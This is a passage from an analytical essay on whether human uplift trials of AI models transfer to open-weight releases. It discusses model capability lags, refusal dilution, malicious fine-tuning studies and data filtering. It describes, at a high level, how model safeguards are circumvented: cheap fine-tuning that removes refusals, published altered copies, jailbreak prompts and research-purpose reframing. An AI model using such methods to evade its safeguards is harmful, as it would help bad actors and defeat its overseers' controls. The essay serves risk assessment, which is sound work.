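The same calculation would work for skill. Suppose a model raises the success rate of novices by 2 percentage points and that of people with a biology degree by 12. If nine in ten trial participants are novices and the rest have a degree, the average uplift in the trial will be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 points. If half the people who download the model have a degree and the rest are novices, their average uplift will be 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 7 points.

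Webster-Clark and colleagues set out the conditions for this kind of adjustment. Researchers must have measured the characteristics that change the effect and differ between the two groups. Every relevant kind of person in the new group must also have had a chance of being in the trial, so a trial of novices alone gives no estimate of the effect on people with degrees. The treatment must be the same in both settings.

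A change in the form of access breaks this last condition. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* discusses the same problem using breastfeeding as an example. "Starting breastfeeding" doesn't name a single treatment with a single effect on a baby's weight, because it covers mothers who continue for months and mothers who soon stop, and babies who do or don't also get other milk. "Access to a language model" is at least as vague, since it covers both a chat product that refuses some questions and a downloaded copy that refuses none.

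Pearl and Bareinboim represent such differences in a selection diagram, which shows what causes what and has an extra arrow pointing at each mechanism that might differ between the two settings. Leaving out an arrow assumes that the mechanism is the same in both. In the Los Angeles example, the extra arrow points at age, and reweighting the results by age corrects for the difference. For open weights, an arrow points at the outcome, because having the weights may change a person's chance of success by a different amount than API access does. Reweighting the trial's participants can't correct for that, since none of them had the weights. Researchers would need data from people who did, or an additional assumption about how the effects of the two kinds of access compare.

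Carrying a result from one setting to another is easier in drug research, because a pill is much the same everywhere. The methods for doing so are now established enough that the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology has endorsed a set of principles for them, published in *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

### The gap as a sum

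The premises are easier to compare in symbols. Let p(m, a, t, h) be the success rate of people of kind h who use model m with form of access a and tools t, and let p₀(h) be the success rate of the same kind of people with search alone. Uplift in percentage points is then

U(m, a, t, h) = p(m, a, t, h) − p₀(h)

The trial estimates this for its own model, access, tools and people. The release involves another set, m′, a′, t′ and h′. The gap between the two is the sum of four changes, made one at a time:

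U(m′, a′, t′, h′) − U(m, a, t, h) =

- U(m′, a, t, h) − U(m, a, t, h), the change of model
- plus U(m′, a′, t, h) − U(m′, a, t, h), the change of access
- plus U(m′, a′, t′, h) − U(m′, a′, t, h), the change of tools
- plus U(m′, a′, t′, h′) − U(m′, a′, t′, h), the change of people.

Each line starts where the previous one ends, so the intermediate terms cancel and the sum is exact. Premises 1 and 3 of the reassuring argument amount to the claim that the change of model is zero or negative, if training that adds skill counts as a change of model. Premise 2 is the same claim about access, premise 4 about tools and premise 5 about people. Premise 6 concerns the starting value, U(m, a, t, h), which the trial can only estimate.

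The premises are stronger than the conclusion requires, because only the total matters. If better tools added 3 points and a weaker model took away 5, the release would still provide less uplift than the trial found. But a developer who relies on such an offset has to know roughly how large both effects are, which is much harder than knowing that neither is positive.

### Dilution by refusals

Refusals can hide part of what a model is able to do for people. Suppose that 5% of people succeed with search alone and 15% succeed with a model that answers everything. The true gain is 10 points. Now suppose that the version in the trial refuses some questions, and that because of this 40% of its users go back to search and succeed at the control rate. The success rate in the treatment arm is

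0.60 × 15% + 0.40 × 5% = 9% + 2% = 11%

and the trial reports an uplift of 6 points. Users of an altered copy of the same model would gain 10.

Medical trials have a similar problem when patients don't take their pills. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that AI trials report both the effect of being assigned the AI and the effect among people who used it. In the example these are 6 and 10 points, and dividing the 6 by 0.60 gives the 10. This correction works only if the researchers know how many people the refusals turned away, and if those people lost nothing by trying and were otherwise like everyone else. If they wasted so much time on the model that only 3% of them succeeded, the measured uplift would be 5.2 points and the correction would give 8.7 instead of 10.

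Refusals probably diluted the gain much less in the study by Zhang and colleagues. If the roughly 10% of participants who described trouble with safeguards had all performed at the control rate, the gain without refusals would have been a little over 13 points instead of about 12. This figure is rough because the study measured refusals loosely.

In at least one real trial, the verdict changed with the safeguards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had only internet search, another had an unreleased model from the start, and a third planned with search on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Experts scored the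 plans without knowing who had used the model. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material if at least one score rose for both new and revised plans, and each rise was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the score's range.

The model met this standard only for radiological attacks. The developers then added training data aimed at the problem and updated the content moderation system. When they retested the model, it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

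The result from before these changes would be the better starting point for an open-weight release, because users could leave out the moderation system and try to train the new behaviour away. The study can't show how much each change contributed, because the developers made both before the second test. The size of the drop is also unclear, because the main text gives no scores for the second test and the verdict is pass or fail. A fall in the gain from 11% of the range to 9% would have been enough to change the verdict.

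### A weaker model pulls the other way

The dilution example assumed that the altered copy was the same model as the one in the trial. The released model will often be weaker. Suppose that, with no refusals, the tested model would add 10 points and the released model adds 7. The trial's figure of 6 then slightly understates the uplift from the release. If the released model adds only 4 points, the same figure overstates the uplift.

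In general, let g be the tested model's gain without refusals, r the share of users whom refusals return to the control rate, and k the released model's gain as a fraction of g. The trial measures a gain of (1 − r) × g, while the release provides k × g. The trial therefore understates the release's gain whenever k is greater than 1 − r, or 60% in this example. Knowing only that the trial used an API, or only that the open model is weaker, isn't enough to tell whether the trial understates or overstates the release's gain.

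The example also shows why the terms in the sum depend on the order of the changes. Here is the uplift in points for each combination, assuming refusals would turn away 40% of users from either model.

| | With refusals | Without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Released model | 4.2 | 7.0 |

The trial is at the top left and the release is at the bottom right, 1 point higher. Changing the model first subtracts 1.8 points, and removing the refusals then adds 2.8. Removing the refusals first adds 4 points, and changing the model then subtracts 3. Both orders are correct and end at 7, but the effect of removing refusals depends on the order because refusals take away a share of the help a model could give, and that share is worth more points with the stronger model. With four factors there are 24 possible orders.

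If refusals lowered every model's score by the same number of points, the order would make no difference. Factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of another. Gupta and colleagues found a sign of interaction in their trial, where the model's effect seemed to depend on what its user already had. In at least one domain, its effects on new plans and on revised plans were both statistically significant but went in opposite directions.

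Interaction is a practical problem because most evidence comes from studies that change one thing at a time. Suppose a model adds 2 points as an ordinary chat product. Removing its refusals raises this to 4. Giving it tools while it still refuses raises it only to 3, because it declines many of the steps the tools are for. Adding the two studies' results would predict 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points for a copy with tools and no refusals. The true figure could easily be 12 if the tools become fully useful only once the model stops refusing.

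Pearl and Bareinboim call their analysis a worst case because it allows any factor to change the effect of any other. They note that more results can be carried over if one assumes that some factors don't interact. Adding up the effects found in separate uplift studies relies on that assumption, and checking it would take a trial that varied at least two of the factors together.

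## Differences in capability between the tested and the released model

The reassuring argument assumes that the released model is no more capable than the models in the trial. This is usually true while a trial is running, because researchers tend to test the best closed models, and the open-weight models released at the same time are weaker. If novices gain little from the stronger models in the trial, they will probably gain even less from a weaker one they download.

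A trial of a closed model overstates the uplift from open-weight models only until newer open-weight models match the one tested. Suppose a closed model comes out in January and open-weight models need six months to match it. A trial of the January model overstates the uplift from open-weight models until July and may understate it from then on. If the researchers take eight months from the model's release to run the trial and publish, open-weight models will have caught up before anyone can read the result.

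### How far behind open-weight models are

The most recent measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones dates from December 3, 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For each major open-weight release, Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high to the day the weights became public.

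Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because time had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it was released on December 1. Several earlier flagship releases were also about two to six months behind, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days).

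Other general measures give similar figures. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months. All of these figures are well within the "less than one year" that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) gave in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*.

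The lag is somewhat longer for cyberattack skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British institute AISI in July 2026, put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as a closed model four months older. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

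Public benchmarks probably understate the lag. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, which raises its score without making it more capable. GLM-5.2 is a likely example. Z.ai had placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished CAISI programming test.

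None of these figures measures how well a model helps people with biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was much closer to the closed models on science questions than on programming. It scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level questions, against 90.9% for Opus 4.8. On the unpublished programming test, it scored 41.7% against 60.7%. The lag in biological knowledge may therefore be short. But scores above 90% leave little room to tell models apart, and a model that answers exam questions well may not be able to guide a novice through an experiment.

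### When open models overtook the trial's models

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 with open weights in January 2026, five months after the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ended. In April, independent evaluators reported that its dual-use capabilities, meaning skills with both legitimate and harmful applications, were similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both of those closed models are newer than any model in the trial.

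Epoch AI's general scores also put Kimi K2.5 above most of the trial's models, though by less.

| Model | Access | Released | Score | In the laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Closed | April 2025 | 147.3 | From the start |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | May 2025 | 143.4 | From the start |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | June 2025 | 146.7 | From the start |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed | August 2025 | 144.7 | From August |
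| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 150.0 | From August |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | November 2025 | 149.9 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | December 2025 | 153.7 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open weights | January 2026 | 148.2 | No |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open weights | April 2026 | 151.6 | No |

Kimi K2.5 is less than a point above o3, and its confidence interval runs from about 145 to 155, so the two could easily be equal. For comparison, 8 points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The first premise was therefore doubtful for Kimi K2.5, but if it was false, it may have been false only by a small margin. A slightly better model would probably have changed the trial's result only slightly.

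Which model is more capable also depends on the kind of task. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, scores 145.6 on the same index, above Claude Opus 4. But CAISI found it weaker than Opus 4 at programming and cyber tasks in which the model works through many steps by itself. Someone who used only the general index would have concluded too early that open-weight models had caught up with Opus 4 on those tasks.

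The published lags can also mislead readers about how long a trial stays useful. Raschka's method measures how far an open-weight model is behind the first closed model that reached its score. By that method Kimi K2.5 was under six months behind, because GPT-5 had reached the same score in August 2025. But how long a trial of o3 stays useful depends on how long after o3's release an open-weight model caught up with it. Kimi K2.5 came out more than nine months after o3 and barely passed it. Closed models improve in jumps, so a model can keep its lead over open-weight models for longer than the average lag suggests.

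As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are clearly more capable than the models tested in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, matches Claude Fable 5.1, which came out about a year after that trial ended. The first premise is therefore false when the trial's results are applied to the best current open-weight models, though it may still hold for a small or old model.

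As open-weight models improve, a trial that found uplift becomes more useful for showing that a new release could also provide it, because the release is more likely to be at least as capable as the models tested. Kimi K2.5, for example, scored above all the main models that Zhang and colleagues gave their novices, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The same progress makes old trials less useful for showing that a release is safe.

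### Kimi K3 and the choice of comparison

When UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, it was still well behind the best closed models. They had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, had reached step 11.

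Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten. Kimi K3's result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the assessment shows that the model can complete the attack but gives little information about how often it would. The network was also easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders and a deliberately planted route through it.

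The institutes were right to switch off the closed models' system-level safeguards when comparing ability. If a classifier had stopped a closed model at step 5, the model would have looked less capable than Kimi K3 only because of the interruption. Scores without these safeguards also indicate what open-weight models may be able to do a few months later.

Kimi K3 could rank ahead of the closed models in a comparison of the versions the public can use. If the safeguards on the public versions of the closed models usually stopped an attacker at step 8, for example, an attacker could get 9 steps further with Kimi K3, even though it is 11.5 steps behind the closed models in ability. The institutes did not publish how far an attacker gets with the safeguarded versions, so the real difference could be larger or smaller.

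Some evidence suggests that the ranking can reverse. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so an independent replication would be valuable. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 is consistent with their finding about the open-weight model. With the developer's default safeguards, GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an attack on a software flaw.

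The trials by Hong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues differ in the same choice. The first came closer to measuring how much the models can help a novice, and the second came closer to measuring how much help the public could get from closed models in 2025. A trial without safeguards is the better starting point for estimating how much help an open-weight model could give. Estimating how much the release adds also requires knowing how much help people could already get with the safeguards on.

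### Marginal and absolute risk

Besides marginal risk, an assessor can consider absolute risk, the total risk once the model is out. Suppose that the following shares of novices would succeed at some dangerous task:

- 5% with search alone
- 11% with the best closed model as the public can use it
- 12% with the best existing open-weight model
- 13% with a new open-weight model
- 20% with the best closed model without its safeguards.

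The new model raises the success rate by 8 points over search but by only 1 point over the existing open-weight model. A developer who wants to publish it can fairly argue that withholding it would prevent very little. Citing the 20% would not be fair, because no novice has access to that version.

This reasoning matters because open weights have benefits. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and safety research that requires the weights. If a dangerous ability is already available to everyone, blocking the release of another model with the same ability gives up those benefits and barely reduces the risk.

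The objection is that small steps add up. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that adds 1 point, the success rate rises from 5% to 15%, although each of them can truthfully say that their own release added only 1 point. In symbols, with R₀ as the risk before the first release and Rₙ as the risk after the last,

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the order of releases affects which developer seems responsible for added risk. If two developers publish equally capable models a week apart, the first release accounts for all the marginal risk and the second for almost none. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by waiting for a rival to release first.

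For a developer deciding about one model, defenders of marginal risk are right that stopping the tenth release would still prevent only 1 point. But a government writing a rule for all developers is deciding about the whole series, so it should compare a world with all ten releases to a world with none. That comparison needs a fixed baseline, and trials whose control arm has only search come close to providing one.

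A released model that is no more capable than existing ones can still make misuse attempts cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. A release can also make the same ability available on smaller hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year or less. A small model that only equals a large one may therefore give many more people the same ability.

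The baseline should also include defences. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar without safeguards. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected defenders first, and according to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An open-weight model released after defenders have fixed such flaws adds less risk than it would have earlier.

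### Judging a model that nobody can recall

Copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation, so an assessor has to consider both its score on release day and what people could do with the same weights after further training and with better tools.

The capability gap between an open-weight model and a restricted API model can change within months. In July 2026, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on a test of building attacks from known software flaws, against 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), said that the new model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the initial stage on large amounts of text. By September, Fasano and colleagues described GLM-5.3 as strong at building complete attacks by itself, the ability that had led Anthropic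 to restrict Mythos Preview.

Moonshot also trained Kimi K3 further and released the result, Kimi K3.1 Pro, three months after the original, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed models at release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind much stronger closed models.

In both cases the developer trained the model with its own staff, data and computers. Few outsiders could do as much, and a malicious group would probably achieve less. Still, the examples show that the June and July scores were far below what the underlying models could reach with more training. Comparing only those scores with the models in an uplift trial would have left out the capability that later training could add, since copies of the released models remain available to anyone who learns to train them better.

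This argument carries less weight because old models usually stop mattering when better ones replace them. Few attackers would spend money on improving GLM-5.2 once they could download GLM-5.3, so later progress in training may add little to the risk from the older release. But this depends on developers continuing to publish stronger models. If governments or companies decided to stop at some level of capability, the last model released before the stop would remain the best one available, and people could go on improving it for years.

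## Fine-tuning: removing refusals and adding skill

Z.ai and Moonshot improved GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 by training them further, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same. Someone who wants to misuse the model might train it to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, or to give better answers. The second premise of the reassuring argument covers refusals, and the third covers added skill.

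Removing refusals and adding skill are easy to confuse because both raise test scores. Suppose a model scores 0% on a set of dangerous biology questions and a fine-tuned copy scores 30%. The original may have been capable of answering many of the questions but refused, in which case fine-tuning added no knowledge of biology. Or it may have answered incorrectly until fine-tuning added the knowledge it lacked. If the models in an uplift trial never refused, the results already include the effect of removing refusals, but they can't include the effect of skills that someone adds later.

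### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure both effects before it released gpt-oss-120b, a text-only open-weight model with 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of the risk because users can train the refusals away. The researchers therefore trained gpt-oss as a capable attacker might, a method they call malicious fine-tuning, and tested the result.

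The gpt-oss study assumed an attacker who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good attempts), the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The researchers also used the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. Few people who want to cause harm have anything like it, so the study probably overstates what most attackers could have done with gpt-oss at the time.

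First, the researchers trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA. They then tried to add skill by giving one copy specialist biology material and practice at using a web browser, and by training another on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are puzzles solved by exploiting a weakness in a program or a code to find a hidden piece of text.

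For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared the result with a helpful-only version of o3, OpenAI's closed model. Since neither model refused, any difference in their scores reflects ability. They also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They used prompts and repeated attempts, rather than retraining, to get past these models' refusals.

### What the training added

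| Biology test | What it covers | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Mistakes in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | Lower | Too close to all three to separate |
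| TroubleshootingBench | Mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Significantly higher |

The one-point lead over o3 means little. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results for the release version, and there o3 comes first on that test too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

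Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and to browsing. On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned copy beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The released model seldom refused on the other three tests. On the two that involve finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the fine-tuned copy stayed below the expert baseline even after training on material the researchers had made for that purpose.

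The gain in cybersecurity was small. The fine-tuned copy did slightly better than the original on professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. None of the models completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals couldn't help, because the original had never refused a cyber task. The browser hardly helped either. The model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts, and browsing advanced the task in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. The researchers tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, but none added more than four percentage points.

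Participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had o3 from the first day. Even after expensive training by experts, gpt-oss was still roughly at or below o3's level in biology, and it couldn't read the photographs that participants were able to upload. The third premise therefore looked sound in August 2025 for this model and this trial, because an attacker who fine-tuned gpt-oss would probably not have had a better laboratory assistant than the novices in the trial already had.

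### Limits of the study and METR's review

The comparison with other open-weight models was uneven because only gpt-oss received the extra training. Wallace and colleagues say they therefore underestimated what the other models could do at worst. This bias makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion that releasing gpt-oss added little. If similar training had improved Kimi K2, gpt-oss would have added even less. But the study can't show how capable the best open-weight model of 2025 would have been if the same attacker had trained it.

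A larger gap is that the tests had no human participants. They were mostly harmless stand-ins for difficult steps, and scores on them don't measure uplift. Two models with equal scores could help a novice to different degrees if one explains its answers more clearly or notices when the user has misunderstood. The researchers also list reasons they may have missed some of the model's potential: their specialist data was small and patchy, their tools were simple, and they did not put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data.

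Three outside reviewers, including METR, examined the method before the release. OpenAI says they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22. OpenAI counts 9 of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR's table lists 8 as adopted and one as partly addressed. The review had a narrow scope. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI approved the published account, and recommendations had to be feasible for OpenAI to carry out within 14 business days.

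The review nevertheless improved the most important part of the testing. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline, so a higher score there could have changed the verdict. At the reviewers' urging, OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA, added training data that resembled it, and built TroubleshootingBench as a second check.

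METR's main remaining complaint was about the thresholds OpenAI used to conclude that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability. OpenAI applies that label to models that could, among other things, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. When METR asked for the criteria, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it shared neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 or lower, but they can't check how close o3 was to the "High" threshold.

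OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider actors with more resources than the assumed attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up intends no harm, which makes this case more likely than a terrorist group with a million-dollar computing budget. Everyone who downloaded its version would get the added skill for free.

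### What has overtaken the 2025 results

By December 2026, o3 was no longer a useful upper limit on the capability of models an attacker could download. Amazon (2026) published scores for its open-weight model Ergo on a software engineering test whose tasks it keeps private. Ergo scored 65.4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, closed models from the generation after o3's successors, scored 55.3 and 40.8. These programming scores may not carry over to biology. Still, an attacker today would start fine-tuning from a far stronger model than gpt-oss.

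The cybersecurity finding is now the most outdated. In 2025 no model completed a simulated attack without hints, but by July 2026 Kimi K3 had done so once, on a different network. The improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 also shows that further training can add a lot of skill. The gain in OpenAI's study was probably small because of gpt-oss's general weaknesses and because the training set contained only a few hundred puzzles. A model that is better at allocating time and following through on promising approaches might gain much more from the same material.

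OpenAI's numbers have dated more than its method. Before releasing the weights of its Inkling models in 2026, the American company Thinking Machines Lab also ran a fine-tuning study to find their worst-case capabilities, alongside internal tests and tests by four outside organisations. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) concludes that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This is a claim about marginal risk, as was OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss.

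### What it costs to end refusals

The seven-figure budget in OpenAI's study was mainly for adding skill. Removing refusals is much cheaper. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, cites a case in which less than $200 of fine-tuning cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1%. Kimi K2.5 is many times larger, yet the independent evaluators who tested it in April 2026 cut its refusals from 100% to 5% for under $500. The budget in OpenAI's study was at least 2,000 times that. These sums are for computing and exclude the cost of a skilled person's time.

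Most users don't have to remove the safeguards themselves, because people publish altered copies on the same public sites as the originals. One skilled person's work therefore serves everyone who can run the model, and the fact that many users lack that skill offers less protection than it might seem to. For the largest models, hardware is a bigger obstacle than skill, but Hadley points out that users wouldn't need their own hardware if somebody hosted an altered copy and sold access to it.

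Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, reports a pilot that measured how readily models comply with requests related to terrorism. The team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The prompts covered 26 kinds of terrorist misuse, and each had three versions, one stating a harmful purpose, one stating a research purpose, and one stating no purpose. The team tried each prompt once per model and did not retry after refusals.

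Two of the 27 models were publicly available copies that third parties had altered to remove the safety training. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27, 57% of responses were full refusals. If every model answered the same number of prompts, the 25 unaltered models fully refused about 61% of the time, compared with at most 11% for either altered model.

Two altered models are a small sample, and the figures measure only whether a model agrees to help. Hadley also distinguishes models that refuse from models that agree but answer badly. A model that complies with every request may still provide no uplift if its answers are wrong or easy to find with a search engine.

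### Damaged copies and compliant originals

Altering a model can also lower its performance. Hadley warns that this happens often at the largest scale, where the process is uncertain. OpenAI avoided it with gpt-oss, but its staff had built the model and knew how to train it. Someone with $500 and less experience might degrade the model more.

Removing a model's refusals can benefit a user it would otherwise refuse, even if the change makes the model somewhat less capable. Suppose an altered copy loses 10% of the help that the original could give. The user gets more help from the altered copy if refusals had been withholding 40% of that help, but less if they had been withholding only 5%.

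How much refusals withhold depends heavily on the model. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared many models on identical biology prompts. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, refused about 95% of them, including 91.5% of the benign ones. Three models refused fewer than 1%, two of them open-weight (DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B) and one closed (Amazon's Nova Pro). Removing refusals would make Kimi K2.6 far more useful to someone with biology questions. The three most compliant models have almost no refusals to remove, so trying to remove them could only leave the models as they are or damage them.

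These results also suggest that whether a model refuses does not depend simply on whether it is closed or open. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, the two safest models were Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi. Models of both kinds were easy to persuade. Changing only the stated purpose of a request, from harm to research, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. A further 15% of all responses opened with a warning or a refusal and then gave the full content, according to Hadley. More determined users succeed more often. Bengio and colleagues report that prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards worked about half the time when attackers had ten tries, though the rate had been falling.

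Someone who can already get around an ordinary model's refusals gains less from a copy fine-tuned to remove them, so a comparison with an API product shouldn't assume that the product refuses every dangerous request. But the fine-tuned copy is easier to use and more reliable, because the user doesn't have to invent a cover story, repeat the request or worry that the provider will close the account.

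Releasing weights can also weaken the safeguards on closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed models that would be hard to find using the closed models alone. If so, some of the extra misuse that follows a release would occur on API products, and a comparison of open-weight and API access would miss it.

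### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

If refusals are this easy to remove, a developer might try to ensure that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. One approach, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. It hasn't proved durable. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed it. Another is to keep dangerous material out of the training data from the start.

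O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch that differed only in their training data. One learned from the full dataset, and the others learned from versions filtered to remove documents related to dual-use biology. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

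O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that never shows the model the options side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores in other subjects did not fall.

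The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of related scientific text in 10,000 training steps. The models still scored far below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after the main training, had failed within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is a modest amount of training. Each run took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $170 at a rental price of $5 per chip-hour. The researchers expect good data to be a bigger obstacle than computing. The WMDP datasets and tests, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of dangerous material would need rarer expertise. Whether that obstacle lasts depends on how much data is needed, which O'Brien and colleagues say is poorly understood.

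A more serious weakness of filtering is that the filtered models still made good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers gave them one. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore make up for much of what it doesn't know. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, made the models worse at using such passages. But no combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied passages used together.

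O'Brien and colleagues are too optimistic in suggesting that this matters less than it seems to, on the grounds that anyone who can find the passage with a search tool could read it without the model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with only web search did far worse than novices with models, although they could reach most of the same public information. A model that has no specialist knowledge but reads papers well could still give a novice a good part of the help that the models in that study gave.

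Filtering also doesn't make a model less willing to go along with harmful requests. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because a tendency to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise facts and can arise from almost any text, whereas detailed scientific facts come from a small number of documents. On this view, a filtered model might agree to any harmful request and still lack the scientific details to help with it.

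### Why halving the biology data changed little

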